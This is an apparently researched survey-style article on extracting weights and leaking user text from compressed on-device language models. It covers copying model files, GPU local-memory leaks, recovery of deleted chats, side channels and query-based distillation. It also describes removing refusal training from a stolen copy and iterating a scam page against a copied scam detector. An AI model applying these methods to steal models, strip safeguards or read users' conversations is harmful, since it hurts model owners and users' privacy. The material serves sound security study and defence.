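# Model extraction and side-channel leakage from compressed language models on phones and embedded devices

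## What runs on the device, how it is compressed, and who might attack it

Model extraction means obtaining a machine-learning model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without permission. A side channel is information revealed by a computation's running time, memory use, power use or emissions rather than its output. Cryptographers have long used side channels to recover secret keys from chips, and the same kinds of measurement work on neural networks.

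A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it, using numbers called weights that are set during training. The largest models run in data centres, so users send their text to the company, which keeps the weights. An on-device model is stored and run on the user's own hardware, so the company has to send out the weights, but the text can stay on the device. Developers choose on-device models for speed and cost, and above all for privacy. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) lists medical diagnostics, offline legal analysis and mental-health companions among their uses. The device therefore holds two secrets, the company's weights and the user's text.

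### Models in use in 2026

Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones, is on over 140 million devices, according to *Gemma 4*, a post for Android developers (McCullough, 2026). The first phones with the newest version, Gemini Nano 4, were Google's Pixel 11 series and Samsung's latest foldables, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. Google does not publish Nano's weights, but McCullough states that the model is based on Gemma 4, a family of open models that anyone may download under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The two sizes of Nano 4 are Nano 4 Fast, which derives from Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full, which derives from Gemma 4 E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026).

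The sizes of the two Gemma models depend on which parts are counted. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 5 billion weights for E2B and 8 billion for E4B, of which 2.3 and 4.5 billion are "effective". Most of the rest are in lookup tables that give each layer a vector for each token. For text alone, the report gives memory use of 4.6 GB for E2B, or 0.8 GB after compression, and 9.0 GB for E4B, or 2.3 GB after compression. These figures appear to exclude the lookup tables, since E2B's 2.3 billion effective weights at two bytes each already take up 4.6 GB. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 and 5.9 GB for the two models, probably because its figures include more of their parts.

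Apple has two models of its own that run on its phones. Apple says AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The larger model stays in flash storage, and the phone copies into working memory only the groups of weights ("experts") that a small routing block selects for the prompt. This model needs a device with at least 12 GB of memory, which in June 2026 meant the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). Both models serve Apple Intelligence, the AI features of iOS 27. Christoffel's *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (2026) reports that these features now take up to 14 GB of storage on newer iPhones, compared with 8 GB before.

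Apple doesn't publish its models' weights, so outsiders have to measure the models themselves. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed a Mac running Core Advanced and found all 20 billion weights in a 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits per weight. He used a tracing tool included with the Mac that shows which parts of a file the system reads, but not their contents. He didn't open any model files because Apple's licence bars reverse engineering.

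People also install open models themselves. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 or 3 billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. It puts the limit for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion weights of 4 bits each. That limit may not last. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) relays a report by The Information that a startup, PrismML, has fit an open model of 27 billion weights onto an iPhone 17 Pro. Web browsers can run language models too, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) includes private text processing in the browser among the uses of on-device AI.

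Small boards usually run language models with llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs compressed models on ordinary processors. Alhalawani and colleagues used it to run Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds its defence on the same program and tests it on an Orange Pi, a similar board. Researchers can change and time every line of code in such a system, which nobody outside Google or Apple can do with a phone's built-in model. They therefore have to infer whether results from the boards apply to commercial phones, rather than measure it directly.

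Gemini Nano's kinship with Gemma matters for extraction because someone who wants Nano's weights can start from a public model that very likely has the same layers and similar weights. Only the changes Google made through further training and optimisation after Gemma remain secret, and Google's announcements do not give their size. If the changes are small, a thief has little left to steal, but a defence that disguises the weights is also weaker, because an attacker can compare the disguised weights with Gemma's. Apple's case is less clear. Apple says that it built its models in collaboration with Google, and Simon found that their tokenizer, which cuts text into units, has the same vocabulary size as Gemma 3's. A shared vocabulary size is weak evidence about the weights.

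### Distillation and quantisation

Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The larger is the teacher and the smaller the student, in the customary terms that Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, also use. In its classic form both models read the same text. At each position the teacher assigns a probability p(v) to every token v that might come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and the student assigns its own probability r(v). Training then adjusts the student's weights to shrink the gap between the two, which engineers often measure as

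D = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / r(v) ),

summed over the vocabulary. D is zero only when the student agrees with the teacher on every token. These probabilities hold more information than the bare text does. If the text continues with "coffee" and the teacher gave "coffee" 66% and "tea" 33%, the student's training reflects that "tea" would have been nearly as good. A cheaper variant drops the probabilities and trains the student on passages that the teacher has written.

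*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes Apple's 2026 models as distilled from unspecified Gemini models, which goes further than Apple's own wording. If that is right, Apple's models were distilled from closed models, and no public model is as closely related to them as Gemma is to Nano. Distillation also matters for security because the student's trainer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Anyone who can query a model enough times can distill it, with or without permission.

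Quantisation leaves the number of weights alone and shrinks each one. Training typically produces weights of 16 bits. Quantisation stores them as small integers, often of 4 or 8 bits, with a scale factor for each group. With w for a weight, q for its integer and s for the scale of the group,

w ≈ s · q.

A group of weights such as 0.42, −0.70, 0.13 and 0.28 can be stored as signed 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. A simple scheme divides the largest absolute value in the group by 7, which gives s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. It then divides each weight by s and rounds to the nearest integer.

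| Weight w | w / s | Stored integer q | Recovered value s · q | Rounding error w − s · q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.28 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

No error can exceed half the scale, here 0.05. A model of 3 billion weights takes 6 GB at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit total to about 1.7 GB.

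The scheme handles outliers poorly. If the second weight had been −7.0, the scale would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would all have rounded to zero. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains that Meta addressed this in Llama 3.2 partly with SpinQuant, which learns rotation matrices that suppress outliers before rounding. Google and Apple use quantisation-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the final weights still work once rounded. Apple's earlier 3-billion-weight model used palettisation, in which each stored integer points to an entry in a short table of values instead of being multiplied by a scale.

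A label such as "4-bit" is therefore an average at best. Google DeepMind's format for phones mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and rounds the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, to 8 bits. The Llama file on the Raspberry Pi uses a 4-bit format, but Alhalawani and colleagues report that its last layer has 6-bit weights. An attacker who tries to recover a 4-bit integer from power measurements has 16 candidates to test, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, but must still find the scales. An attacker who copies the whole file gets only the rounded weights, but those are the ones the product runs on.

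### One step of text generation

A language model generates text one token at a time, going through the same stages for each token. The tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and Gemma 4 has one of about 262,000.

The program next uses the token's number to look up one row of a large table. That row, a vector of 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B, represents the token from then on. The address that the processor reads depends directly on the token, so the lookup is a natural target for attacks on the processor's cache.

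In this model, the vectors then go through a stack of 16 transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both consist mainly of multiplications of activations by weights, and attackers who want the weights measure these multiplications. To avoid repeating work, the program keeps intermediate results for all earlier positions in memory, in the key-value cache. This cache is a transformed record of the conversation, and for Gemma 4 E2B it takes only about 0.05 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens.

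After the last block and a rescaling step, the model has a hidden state h, the vector that it has computed for the current position. The output layer, a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, turns h into scores:

z = Wh.

The entries of z are the logits, one score for each possible next token. In Llama 3.2 1B, W has 128,256 rows and 2,048 columns, so this multiplication involves about 263 million weights. It took about 22.5 milliseconds per token on the Raspberry Pi, with the processor fixed at 1,500 MHz. Alhalawani and colleagues aimed their probe at this step because it is a long, regular stretch of arithmetic on numbers that depend on the text.

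For example, suppose h = (2, −1) and the vocabulary contains three tokens, whose rows in W are (1.0, 0.5) for "tea", (0.8, −0.6) for "coffee" and (−0.5, 1.0) for "rain". The score for "tea" is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Similarly, "coffee" gets 2.2 and "rain" gets −2.0. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each and divides by the sum, which gives 33%, 66% and 1%. It then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It converts the token's number back into text, appends the token to the sequence and starts again with the lookup.

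Two properties of h come up repeatedly in the attacks. First, h depends on all the text so far, so it carries information about the prompt as well as the next word. Second, anyone who knows W, which is public for an open model, can multiply it by a good estimate of h to find the likely next token.

The program first processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the key-value cache, in a phase called prefill. It then generates tokens one at a time, in a phase called decoding. An oscilloscope shows one wide burst for prefill and then a shorter burst for each further token. Phones add complications that the boards in these experiments mostly lack. Gemma 4 comes with a small draft model that proposes several tokens ahead for the main model to check, and Simon found a draft model in Apple's system too. On a phone that uses a draft model, bursts may not match tokens one to one, so an attack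 that relies on that match would need changes.

### Assets and attackers

The weights are the most valuable asset. Wang and colleagues note that developing a proprietary model may cost millions of dollars and that a leak would undo its maker's competitive advantage. The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is worth less on its own, but an attacker needs it to interpret measurements. It is already public for open models and their close relatives. The user's assets are the prompts and outputs. A prompt can reveal more than the user typed, because apps now automatically add personal data to it to tailor the answer. Intermediate values such as the hidden state and the key-value cache can expose both the model and the user's text. Wang and colleagues guard them because they may help someone steal the model, while Alhalawani and colleagues recover hidden states to get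 the user's words.

Attackers differ in what they can touch.

| Attacker | Within reach | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| The device's owner | Files, memory once the phone's restrictions are off, any number of questions, the circuit board | Weights |
| Another app | The system model's public interface; caches that it shares with the model | Text; an imitation of the model |
| A compromised operating system | All files and all ordinary memory | Weights and text |
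| A person with a probe | Power use or electromagnetic emissions, no software | Text on someone else's device; weights on their own |

Encrypting the model file does not stop a compromised operating system from reading the weights, because they must be decrypted before the processor can compute with them. This has led to interest in hardware that the operating system does not control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the device whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. The ordinary operating system and its apps, called the normal world, can only request results from the TEE. Wang and colleagues use TrustZone, the TEE built into many Arm processors, and assume that anything in the normal world might try to steal the model.

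An attacker with a probe needs none of this software access. In Alhalawani and colleagues' scenario, the attacker holds a small antenna close to the processor and records its emissions while the device works as usual. To interpret the recordings, the attacker must first learn how the leak relates to the secret. A profiling attack learns this from labelled traces, which are recordings made while the secret was known, and then applies it to unlabelled ones. The attacker can gather the labelled traces on a reference device of the same type and needs the victim's device only for the final recordings.

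The phone's owner can be either the attacker or the victim, depending on whether the secret is the model's weights or the owner's text. An owner who wants the weights can remove the phone's restrictions, query the model continuously, practise on a second phone and spend months on the attack. Most of the phone's normal protections don't protect the weights, because the owner knows the passcode. When the secret is the text, the attacker is whoever wrote the malicious app or gets near the device for a few minutes, and the passcode and the isolation between apps help protect the owner. An owner who breaks that isolation to get at the weights also exposes their own conversations.

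A claim that a device is "secure" therefore means little unless it specifies what is protected and from whom. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang and colleagues try to keep the weights from the device's owner and from a hostile operating system, but they exclude side channels and physical attacks on memory. Alhalawani and colleagues assume an attacker who has only physical proximity. A phone could fully meet the goal of *TZ-LLM* and still leak its user's words to an antenna. Research on attacks and defences also differs in focus. Among the 71 works that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers concern intellectual property such as the weights, compared with half of the defence papers.

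## Reading models and conversations directly from storage and memory

The simplest way to obtain a model's weights is to copy them from the device, which requires no queries or measuring equipment. The same kind of access can expose the user's text, because programs leave parts of a conversation in memory, sometimes after the user has deleted it.

### Where the weights are exposed

An attacker can look for a model's weights in the app package, in files the app downloads after installation, in the app's memory while the model runs, and in compiled code.

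An app package is the archive that a phone downloads from an app store. Anyone can download it to a computer and unpack it with standard tools, so a model inside has no real protection unless the developer adds some. Apps usually download large models separately later and keep them in their own storage area on the phone. Android stops other apps from reading the private part of this area, but it can't stop an owner who has rooted the phone, which means removing the system's restrictions.

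Developers can encrypt the model file so that an attacker can't read it just by unpacking the app. But the app has to decrypt the weights before using them, so whoever controls the phone can read them from working memory without breaking the cipher. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of extraction attacks and defences, describes this as the basic assumption of memory attacks. The attacker still has to find the weights among the app's other data, but widely used frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch lay them out in a known format.

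Two kinds of protection keep readable weights out of ordinary memory. One is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers but requires a lot of computation. The other is a trusted execution environment (TEE), as in *TZ-LLM*.

Some developers compile the whole model into a program, so that each layer becomes one or more functions in machine code. No file then lists the layers, so an attacker has to work out from the code what each function computes.

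Nayan and colleagues use the example of a health app that runs a diagnostic model on a phone to show how these protections interact. The attacker unpacks the app, finds that the model file is encrypted, and searches the app's memory instead. If the developer has moved the model into a TEE, the attacker can try side channels or train an imitation on the model's answers. Blocking only one route may therefore just lead the attacker to switch to another.

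### Extraction studies on phone apps

Researchers began counting exposed models in 2019, when a tool called DL Sniffer unpacked 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 deep-learning models. According to Nayan and colleagues, developers had obfuscated 39.2% of these models, for instance by making their structure hard to read, and encrypted 19.2%, so at least about 42% had neither protection.

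A later study by Sun and colleagues used a tool called ModelXray to examine apps from three app stores. The share of models without any protection ranged from 34% to 76% across the stores. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as finding that 41% of the machine-learning apps did not protect their models, and that the researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did. If that 66% held for every protected app, about 80% of the apps would have been open to extraction. The researchers also found a single model in more than 80 apps, so one extraction could expose many products.

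These studies show how often researchers could access a model, but an attacker also wants to use it. An app typically prepares the model's input and interprets its numerical output, and without those steps the weights may be useless. Li and colleagues describe an earlier tool, DeMistify, that reuses the app's own services along with the model, so the attacker can run the surrounding code without understanding it. DeMistify ran the models successfully in 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 82.73%.

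Extraction from apps is also easier to reproduce than most other attacks on models. Nayan and colleagues reproduced three of the four attacks they list that start from the app's files. They reproduced only two of the 14 that intercept side channels or internal data traffic, mostly because the other researchers had not released their code. Fewer people have checked the side-channel results, but that doesn't mean the results are wrong.

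The percentages from the app studies describe developers' habits around 2019 to 2021, when an on-device model was typically a small network for recognising images or faces. They are not estimates of how many of today's phone apps leave a language model exposed.

### Recovering a model from compiled code

NeuroDeX tries to recover a model from its compiled program. Li and colleagues tested it on programs from two compilers, TVM and GLOW. They assumed that the attacker has the complete program and can run it and monitor its memory. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the model.

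NeuroDeX first converts the machine code into something closer to readable source code and works out which operation each function performs. It identifies some operations from the sizes of the function's inputs and outputs. For the others, it gives the code to a large language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments), which chooses from a list of candidate operations.

It then recovers each operation's settings, which can often be inferred from the code. Average pooling, for example, replaces a square patch of an image with its mean. If the code multiplies by 0.020408, which is 1/49, the patch must be 7 by 7. GPT-4o sometimes got such details wrong. In one case, it took 1/169 to mean a patch of width 17 instead of 13.

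Finally, NeuroDeX runs the program once and records the memory addresses that each function uses. If one function writes to an address and another reads from it, the layers they implement are connected. The program also has to read the weights from memory, so NeuroDeX copies them from those addresses. Any valid input works, because an image classifier of this kind performs the same operations on every image.

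Li and colleagues tested 96 programs made from 12 models. For the 88 programs with unquantised weights, the rebuilt models gave practically the same outputs as the originals after the researchers corrected occasional errors, some by hand. The other eight programs used quantised weights, and their rebuilt models gave the same top label as the originals for 72% of test images on average. The original's label was among the rebuilt model's top five for 86%.

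The loss comes mainly from the scale factors. An attacker who copies an integer q also needs the scale s to compute the weight s · q. The compiler merges the scales with other multiplications, so when the scales differ between layers, the attacker may recover each layer's weights only up to an unknown multiple. NeuroDeX estimates these multiples by running images through the original program and training the copy to produce the same outputs, keeping the recovered weights fixed.

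This takes far less data than training a whole model. With the same 5,000 images, a network that had the correct structure but random starting weights agreed with the original at most 0.6% of the time. For programs with separate scales for different layers, NeuroDeX reached at least 73% agreement on every model. Its results varied more for programs that used one scale throughout, and the worst agreed with the original on only 26.4% of images. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the small size of some networks, which makes them sensitive to rounding.

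Quantisation therefore made the compiled models harder to copy exactly, but it didn't keep the weights secret. It would offer even less protection to a model in an ordinary file, because the file normally includes the scales needed to run the model.

### How far the results apply to language models

The 12 models in the NeuroDeX experiments all process images and have between about 60,000 and 138 million weights. The output layer of Llama 3.2 1B alone has nearly twice as many weights as the largest of these models. Li and colleagues expect NeuroDeX to need considerable further work to handle language models, because a compiler breaks a transformer's attention mechanism into many low-level operations. They also knew of no mature way to compile a language model into a standalone program for edge devices.

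An attacker rarely needs to decompile a language model, though. The programs that run these models usually keep the weights in a separate file and load them at startup. The source code of llama.cpp is also public, so an attacker already knows what each layer does. The difficulties Li and colleagues describe therefore do little to protect a typical language model on a phone.

The memory attack applies more directly to language models, because they also have to multiply by their weights. A larger model takes longer to copy, but the attack works the same way. However, a single copy of working memory would miss most of the weights of a model such as AFM 3 Core Advanced, because most of that model stays in flash storage.

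Statistics about app packages apply poorly to language models. An app that uses Gemini Nano on Android or Apple's built-in model calls a model that belongs to the system, so its own package doesn't contain the weights. Many other chat apps let users download open models, whose weights are already public. The app studies didn't measure apps with their own fine-tuned models or closed models that a company distributes widely, which are the cases that matter most.

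### Chrome's 4 GB file

Gemini Nano also runs in Google's Chrome browser on desktop and laptop computers. In April 2026 Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and privacy campaigner, found a file of about 4 GB called weights.bin in a Chrome profile he had created for automated tests. No one had typed or clicked anything in it. His That Privacy Guy article, *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, uses the Mac's log of file changes to show that the installation took about 14 minutes. A reporter then found the same file on his own Mac, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*.

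Google did not dispute what the file was. It told Android Authority that it had offered Gemini Nano for Chrome since 2024, according to *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026). Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reports that Google was also adding a way to delete the file from Chrome's settings. Hanff had complained that Chrome downloads the model again after a user deletes it.

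The public argument was about consent and disk space, but the file also matters for model extraction because Chrome places a copy of Nano's unpublished weights on any computer with suitable hardware. On the Mac that Hanff examined, the user's own account could read the file, so copying it would not require root access or a search of the browser's memory.

Someone who has the file can't necessarily run it. Another program would need the right tokenizer and would have to know how the file arranges the weights, how it stores the scales, and how the layers connect. Chrome also installed a configuration file and two cache files next to the weights, and registered four smaller models that Hanff identifies as handling text safety and prompt routing. The model's behaviour inside Chrome may depend on some of these. Nano is related to Gemma, which probably makes the layout easier to work out, but Hanff's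 evidence covers only where the file was and how it arrived, and doesn't establish that it works outside Chrome.

Open models avoid this problem by design. A file in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, contains the weights and a description of the model, including the number of layers and vocabulary size. Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, used such descriptions to identify the exact file that an app had been running. Anyone who has a GGUF file can run the model almost at once. With a closed format, an attacker may find it easier to call the model through the company's own program, as DeMistify did with apps, than to build a replacement.

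### What an attacker gains from a copy

The most obvious gain from extracting a model is free use. Someone with a working copy can put it into a competing product or run it on hardware the developer never intended, without paying for the research behind it. If the model already runs free of charge on the user's device, the main benefit is that the copy has no quota and the developer can't update it or switch it off. All of this may still be illegal.

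Someone who has a copy of the model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, and further training on examples of compliance can weaken or remove them. Filters that run as separate programs are even easier to remove, because the holder can run the model without them. Xu and colleagues cite modified local models that produce malicious content as one reason investigators need better tools.

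Quantisation makes such retraining slightly awkward, because training changes weights in small steps and a stored integer can't change by a fraction. If the scale is 0.10 and a training step would change a weight by 0.01, rounding will usually cancel the change. The usual solutions are to convert the weights back to 16-bit numbers before training, or to leave them unchanged and train a small set of additional weights alongside them. Retraining a 4-bit copy is therefore less convenient than retraining the original weights, but not by enough to protect the safeguards.

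Finally, an attacker who has the weights can carry out white-box attacks. They can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, which lets them search for an input that causes a mistake much more efficiently than someone who can only query the model. Hanff lists scam detection among the features that use Nano in Chrome. An attacker who could run Nano separately could test a fraudulent page against it many times, adjusting the wording until the model no longer flagged it, before putting the page online.

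Such an input would probably work on every computer with the same version of the model. It might also work on related models, such as other versions trained from the same starting weights, but an attacker would have to test it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that attacks using manipulated inputs account for roughly a third of the attack literature they reviewed, and that none of the defence papers addressed these attacks. Nayan and colleagues also describe a risk to people whose data was used in training, since access to the weights makes it easier to test whether the training data included a particular record.

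Anyone can already retrain Gemma or search it for weaknesses, so a stolen copy of Nano mainly lets an attacker be certain that an input works on the model people actually use.

### Conversations left in graphics memory

Phones and computers often run language models on the graphics processor, or GPU. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw in several makers' GPUs that let one app read data another had left behind. Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the company, discovered the flaw, which is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-4969.

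A GPU runs short programs called kernels, normally one after another. Each of its compute units has a small, fast working area called local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB, where a kernel copies numbers it needs to use repeatedly. On the affected GPUs, neither the hardware nor its driver reliably cleared this area before the next kernel started, so a kernel from a different app could read whatever remained.

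To test for the flaw, the researchers wrote one program that repeatedly filled local memory with a known value and another that looked for that value. They ran both on 11 devices with GPUs from seven makers and saw the leak on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD.

They then reconstructed a chatbot's answers on a desktop computer with a large AMD GPU, an RX 7900 XT. The victim program was llama.cpp, running a quantised model with 7 billion weights. In the first stage, the attacking program collected fragments of the weights, about 80 MB over one pass through the model. That is far too little to copy the model but enough to identify which public model it is, so the attacker can then download the full weights.

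In the second stage, the program waited for the output layer. The matrix W, at about 128 MB, was much too large to steal from local memory, but the hidden state h was only about 4 KB and fit completely. The attacker could take h from the leak and W from the public model, calculate z = Wh, and read off the next token. Repeating this for each token recovered most of the chatbot's answer. Some words were repeated or missing, and occasionally a related word replaced the right one.

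The version of llama.cpp used in the demonstration did not keep the whole hidden state in local memory, so the researchers replaced its multiplication code with their own, which did. They describe their version as the more standard way to write such code, and they believe a more elaborate attack would have worked without the change. The experiment shows that the method works on the modified program, but not how well it would have worked on the original.

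The evidence for phones is weaker because the reconstructed chat came from the desktop GPU. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also used the flaw on iPhones, iPads and Android devices to create covert channels, in which two cooperating programs secretly pass data to each other. This confirms that data can cross between apps on those devices. However, Trail of Bits could not run the listening app's GPU code in the background on phones while another app was in use, so the attack worked only if the two apps were side by side on the screen or the user switched quickly between them.

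On a phone, the attacker's main difficulty would be reading the memory at the right moment, once for every token. Memory size would be less of an obstacle. Qualcomm's Adreno 740, a phone GPU, has 8 compute units, compared with 84 in the desktop GPU. With 16 to 64 KB of memory each, the 8 units would hold 128 to 512 KB in total. The hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, which take up 8 KB at four bytes each, so it would fit in a single unit.

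Trail of Bits gave the following picture of mobile GPUs when it published the flaw in January 2024.

| GPU maker | Evidence of the leak | Fixes at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Seen on several devices, including a MacBook Air with the M2 chip | A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, and an older iPad Air appeared to have one; the M2 laptop still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Seen | Firmware version 2.07 fixed some devices |
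| Imagination | Not seen by Trail of Bits, but Google observed it on some GPUs | A driver release of December 2023 fixed it |
| Arm | Not seen; Arm confirmed that its GPUs were unaffected | None needed |

The fix is for the GPU to clear local memory after each kernel, before any other kernel can run. One AMD driver cleared it with a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could run before that one. App developers can also clear the memory themselves at the end of each kernel, but much of the relevant code is in libraries they didn't write. Browsers that use WebGPU, a standard that gives web pages access to the GPU, appeared safe because WebGPU sets local memory to known values before a page can read it.

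Phone updates depend on the manufacturer, so older phones may never have received a fix. Fixes can be uneven on Linux computers too. Freexian's *CVE-2023-4969* lists the firmware package as still vulnerable in one older release of Debian and fixed in newer releases.

### Recovering deleted conversations

A conversation can also remain in ordinary memory after the user deletes it. Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech built ORISA, a forensic tool that recovers such conversations from Android apps and loads them into a new session. An investigator can then question the model about what the user told it.

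The tool depends on the list of token numbers for the text so far and the key-value cache, both of which a chat app keeps while it runs. In an app called Iris, Xu and colleagues saw the cache grow from 7.71 to 19.48 MB over a short conversation. When they deleted the chat, the app discarded its reference to the cache, but the contents stayed in memory, where they remain until an app overwrites them to reuse the space.

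A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. Once a conversation exceeds the window, the app stops giving the model the earliest tokens but may not erase them. ORISA also searches for these tokens.

The tool first finds the model file in the app's storage. It then searches the app's memory for a sequence of valid token IDs, which the model's tokenizer can turn back into text. Next, it locates the key-value cache and checks that each entry matches a recovered token. Finally, it combines the entries the model could still use with those the app had dropped, and loads them all into a new session with a larger context window.

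In the best-known example, the researchers gave 100 invented facts about a project to an assistant in the app ChatterUI. The context window held 256 tokens, and the app's own instructions took up about 120, which left room for only 14 facts at roughly 9.5 tokens each. After the researchers deleted the chat, ORISA rebuilt a session that correctly recalled 26 facts, including some that the original session could no longer use.

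This was one of 60 tests, which covered ten apps, three model families and two window sizes. In every test, ORISA recovered all the tokens and cache entries inside the window. It also recovered an average of 38% of the tokens and 33% of the cache data that had fallen outside it. When prompted to list facts from their context, the rebuilt sessions produced 46 on average, compared with 27 that had fit into the original windows.

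The researchers used very small windows in these tests, of 256 or 512 tokens, so that the conversations would overflow. Most real conversations would fit inside a window of several thousand tokens, so the complete recovery of text inside the window is more worrying for ordinary users than the 12 additional facts in the example.

A rebuilt session can also give false answers, even when it faithfully reproduces the original. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues asked the original and rebuilt sessions the same 450 questions and got matching totals of right and wrong answers. Of these questions, 150 were about things nobody had told the model, and it invented answers to 26 of them. In one case it supplied a passphrase that had never appeared in the chat. The recovered tokens are better evidence because the tokenizer converts them directly into text, so the model can't invent anything.

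ORISA needs much more access than a malicious app would normally have. The researchers used a rooted Pixel 6 and copied the chat app's memory while the app was still running. Police may be able to get the same access with commercial tools that exploit unknown flaws in the phone. Keverenge (2026), in *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted*, adds that the results don't show whether the same method could recover chats held with cloud services.

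All ten apps used llama.cpp. Xu and colleagues also adapted ORISA to mllm, another program for running models on phones. In that test, a rebuilt session recalled 26 facts, while the original window had held 18. They expect ORISA to need similar adjustments for other programs, since any transformer must store its tokens and past calculations in some form. An app could prevent much of this recovery by overwriting the token list and the key-value cache as soon as the user deletes a chat.

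## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't read a model's weights from storage or memory can still ask the model questions. With enough questions and answers, the attacker can train their own model, called a surrogate, to perform like the victim model. If the attacker can also see the logits, the scores behind each choice of token, they can use linear algebra to recover part of the victim's weights.

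### Imitation by query

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the attack in three phases. The attacker prepares prompts, collects the victim's answers, and trains a surrogate on the pairs. If the victim answers the prompt xᵢ with yᵢ, the attacker looks for the surrogate S with the smallest total

Σ L( S(xᵢ), yᵢ ),

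where L is a penalty for departing from the victim's answer. For text, the penalty is usually low when S gives a high probability to each token the victim wrote. This is distillation from text alone, without permission. The attacker normally starts from an open model that already writes fluently, so the training only has to adjust it.

Researchers evaluate a copied model by its task accuracy and its agreement with the victim. If the victim wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a copy that answers "Canberra" scores higher on accuracy but lower on agreement. Someone who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the victim needs agreement, even on its mistakes. Agreement is hard to score for text because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Researchers therefore use average similarity scores, but *Bounded Behavioral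 Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that these averages don't show whether someone could tell the copy from the original.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions. The victim was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, each surrogate started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and each attack was limited to 1,000 queries and text-only answers. Accuracy is the average over six sets of test questions. Similarity is a BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. The scale is adjusted so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1.

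| Attack | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Similarity to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Directly on the victim's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | To prefer the victim's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | On short answers cut out of the victim's text | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | On answers to generated and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | On repeated comparisons of its own answers with the victim's | 57.4% | 0.289 |
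| GAD | Against a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, did about as well as any other. Model Leeching matched SeqKD's accuracy, but its surrogate hardly resembled the victim because the method discards most of the victim's wording. GAD's surrogate scored highest on school mathematics, at 86%, but often repeated itself in open-ended answers.

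These figures rank the attacks but don't measure how much each surrogate learned from the victim. Llama 3.1 could already do many of the tasks, and the comparison doesn't include its score before the attack. More queries didn't reliably improve the surrogates. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same, and its similarity to the victim fell sharply at 10,000. Model Leeching lost accuracy between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

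People also try to copy models this way outside the laboratory. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) cites an NBC News report in which Google says attackers used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone Gemini.

### Unlimited queries on a device

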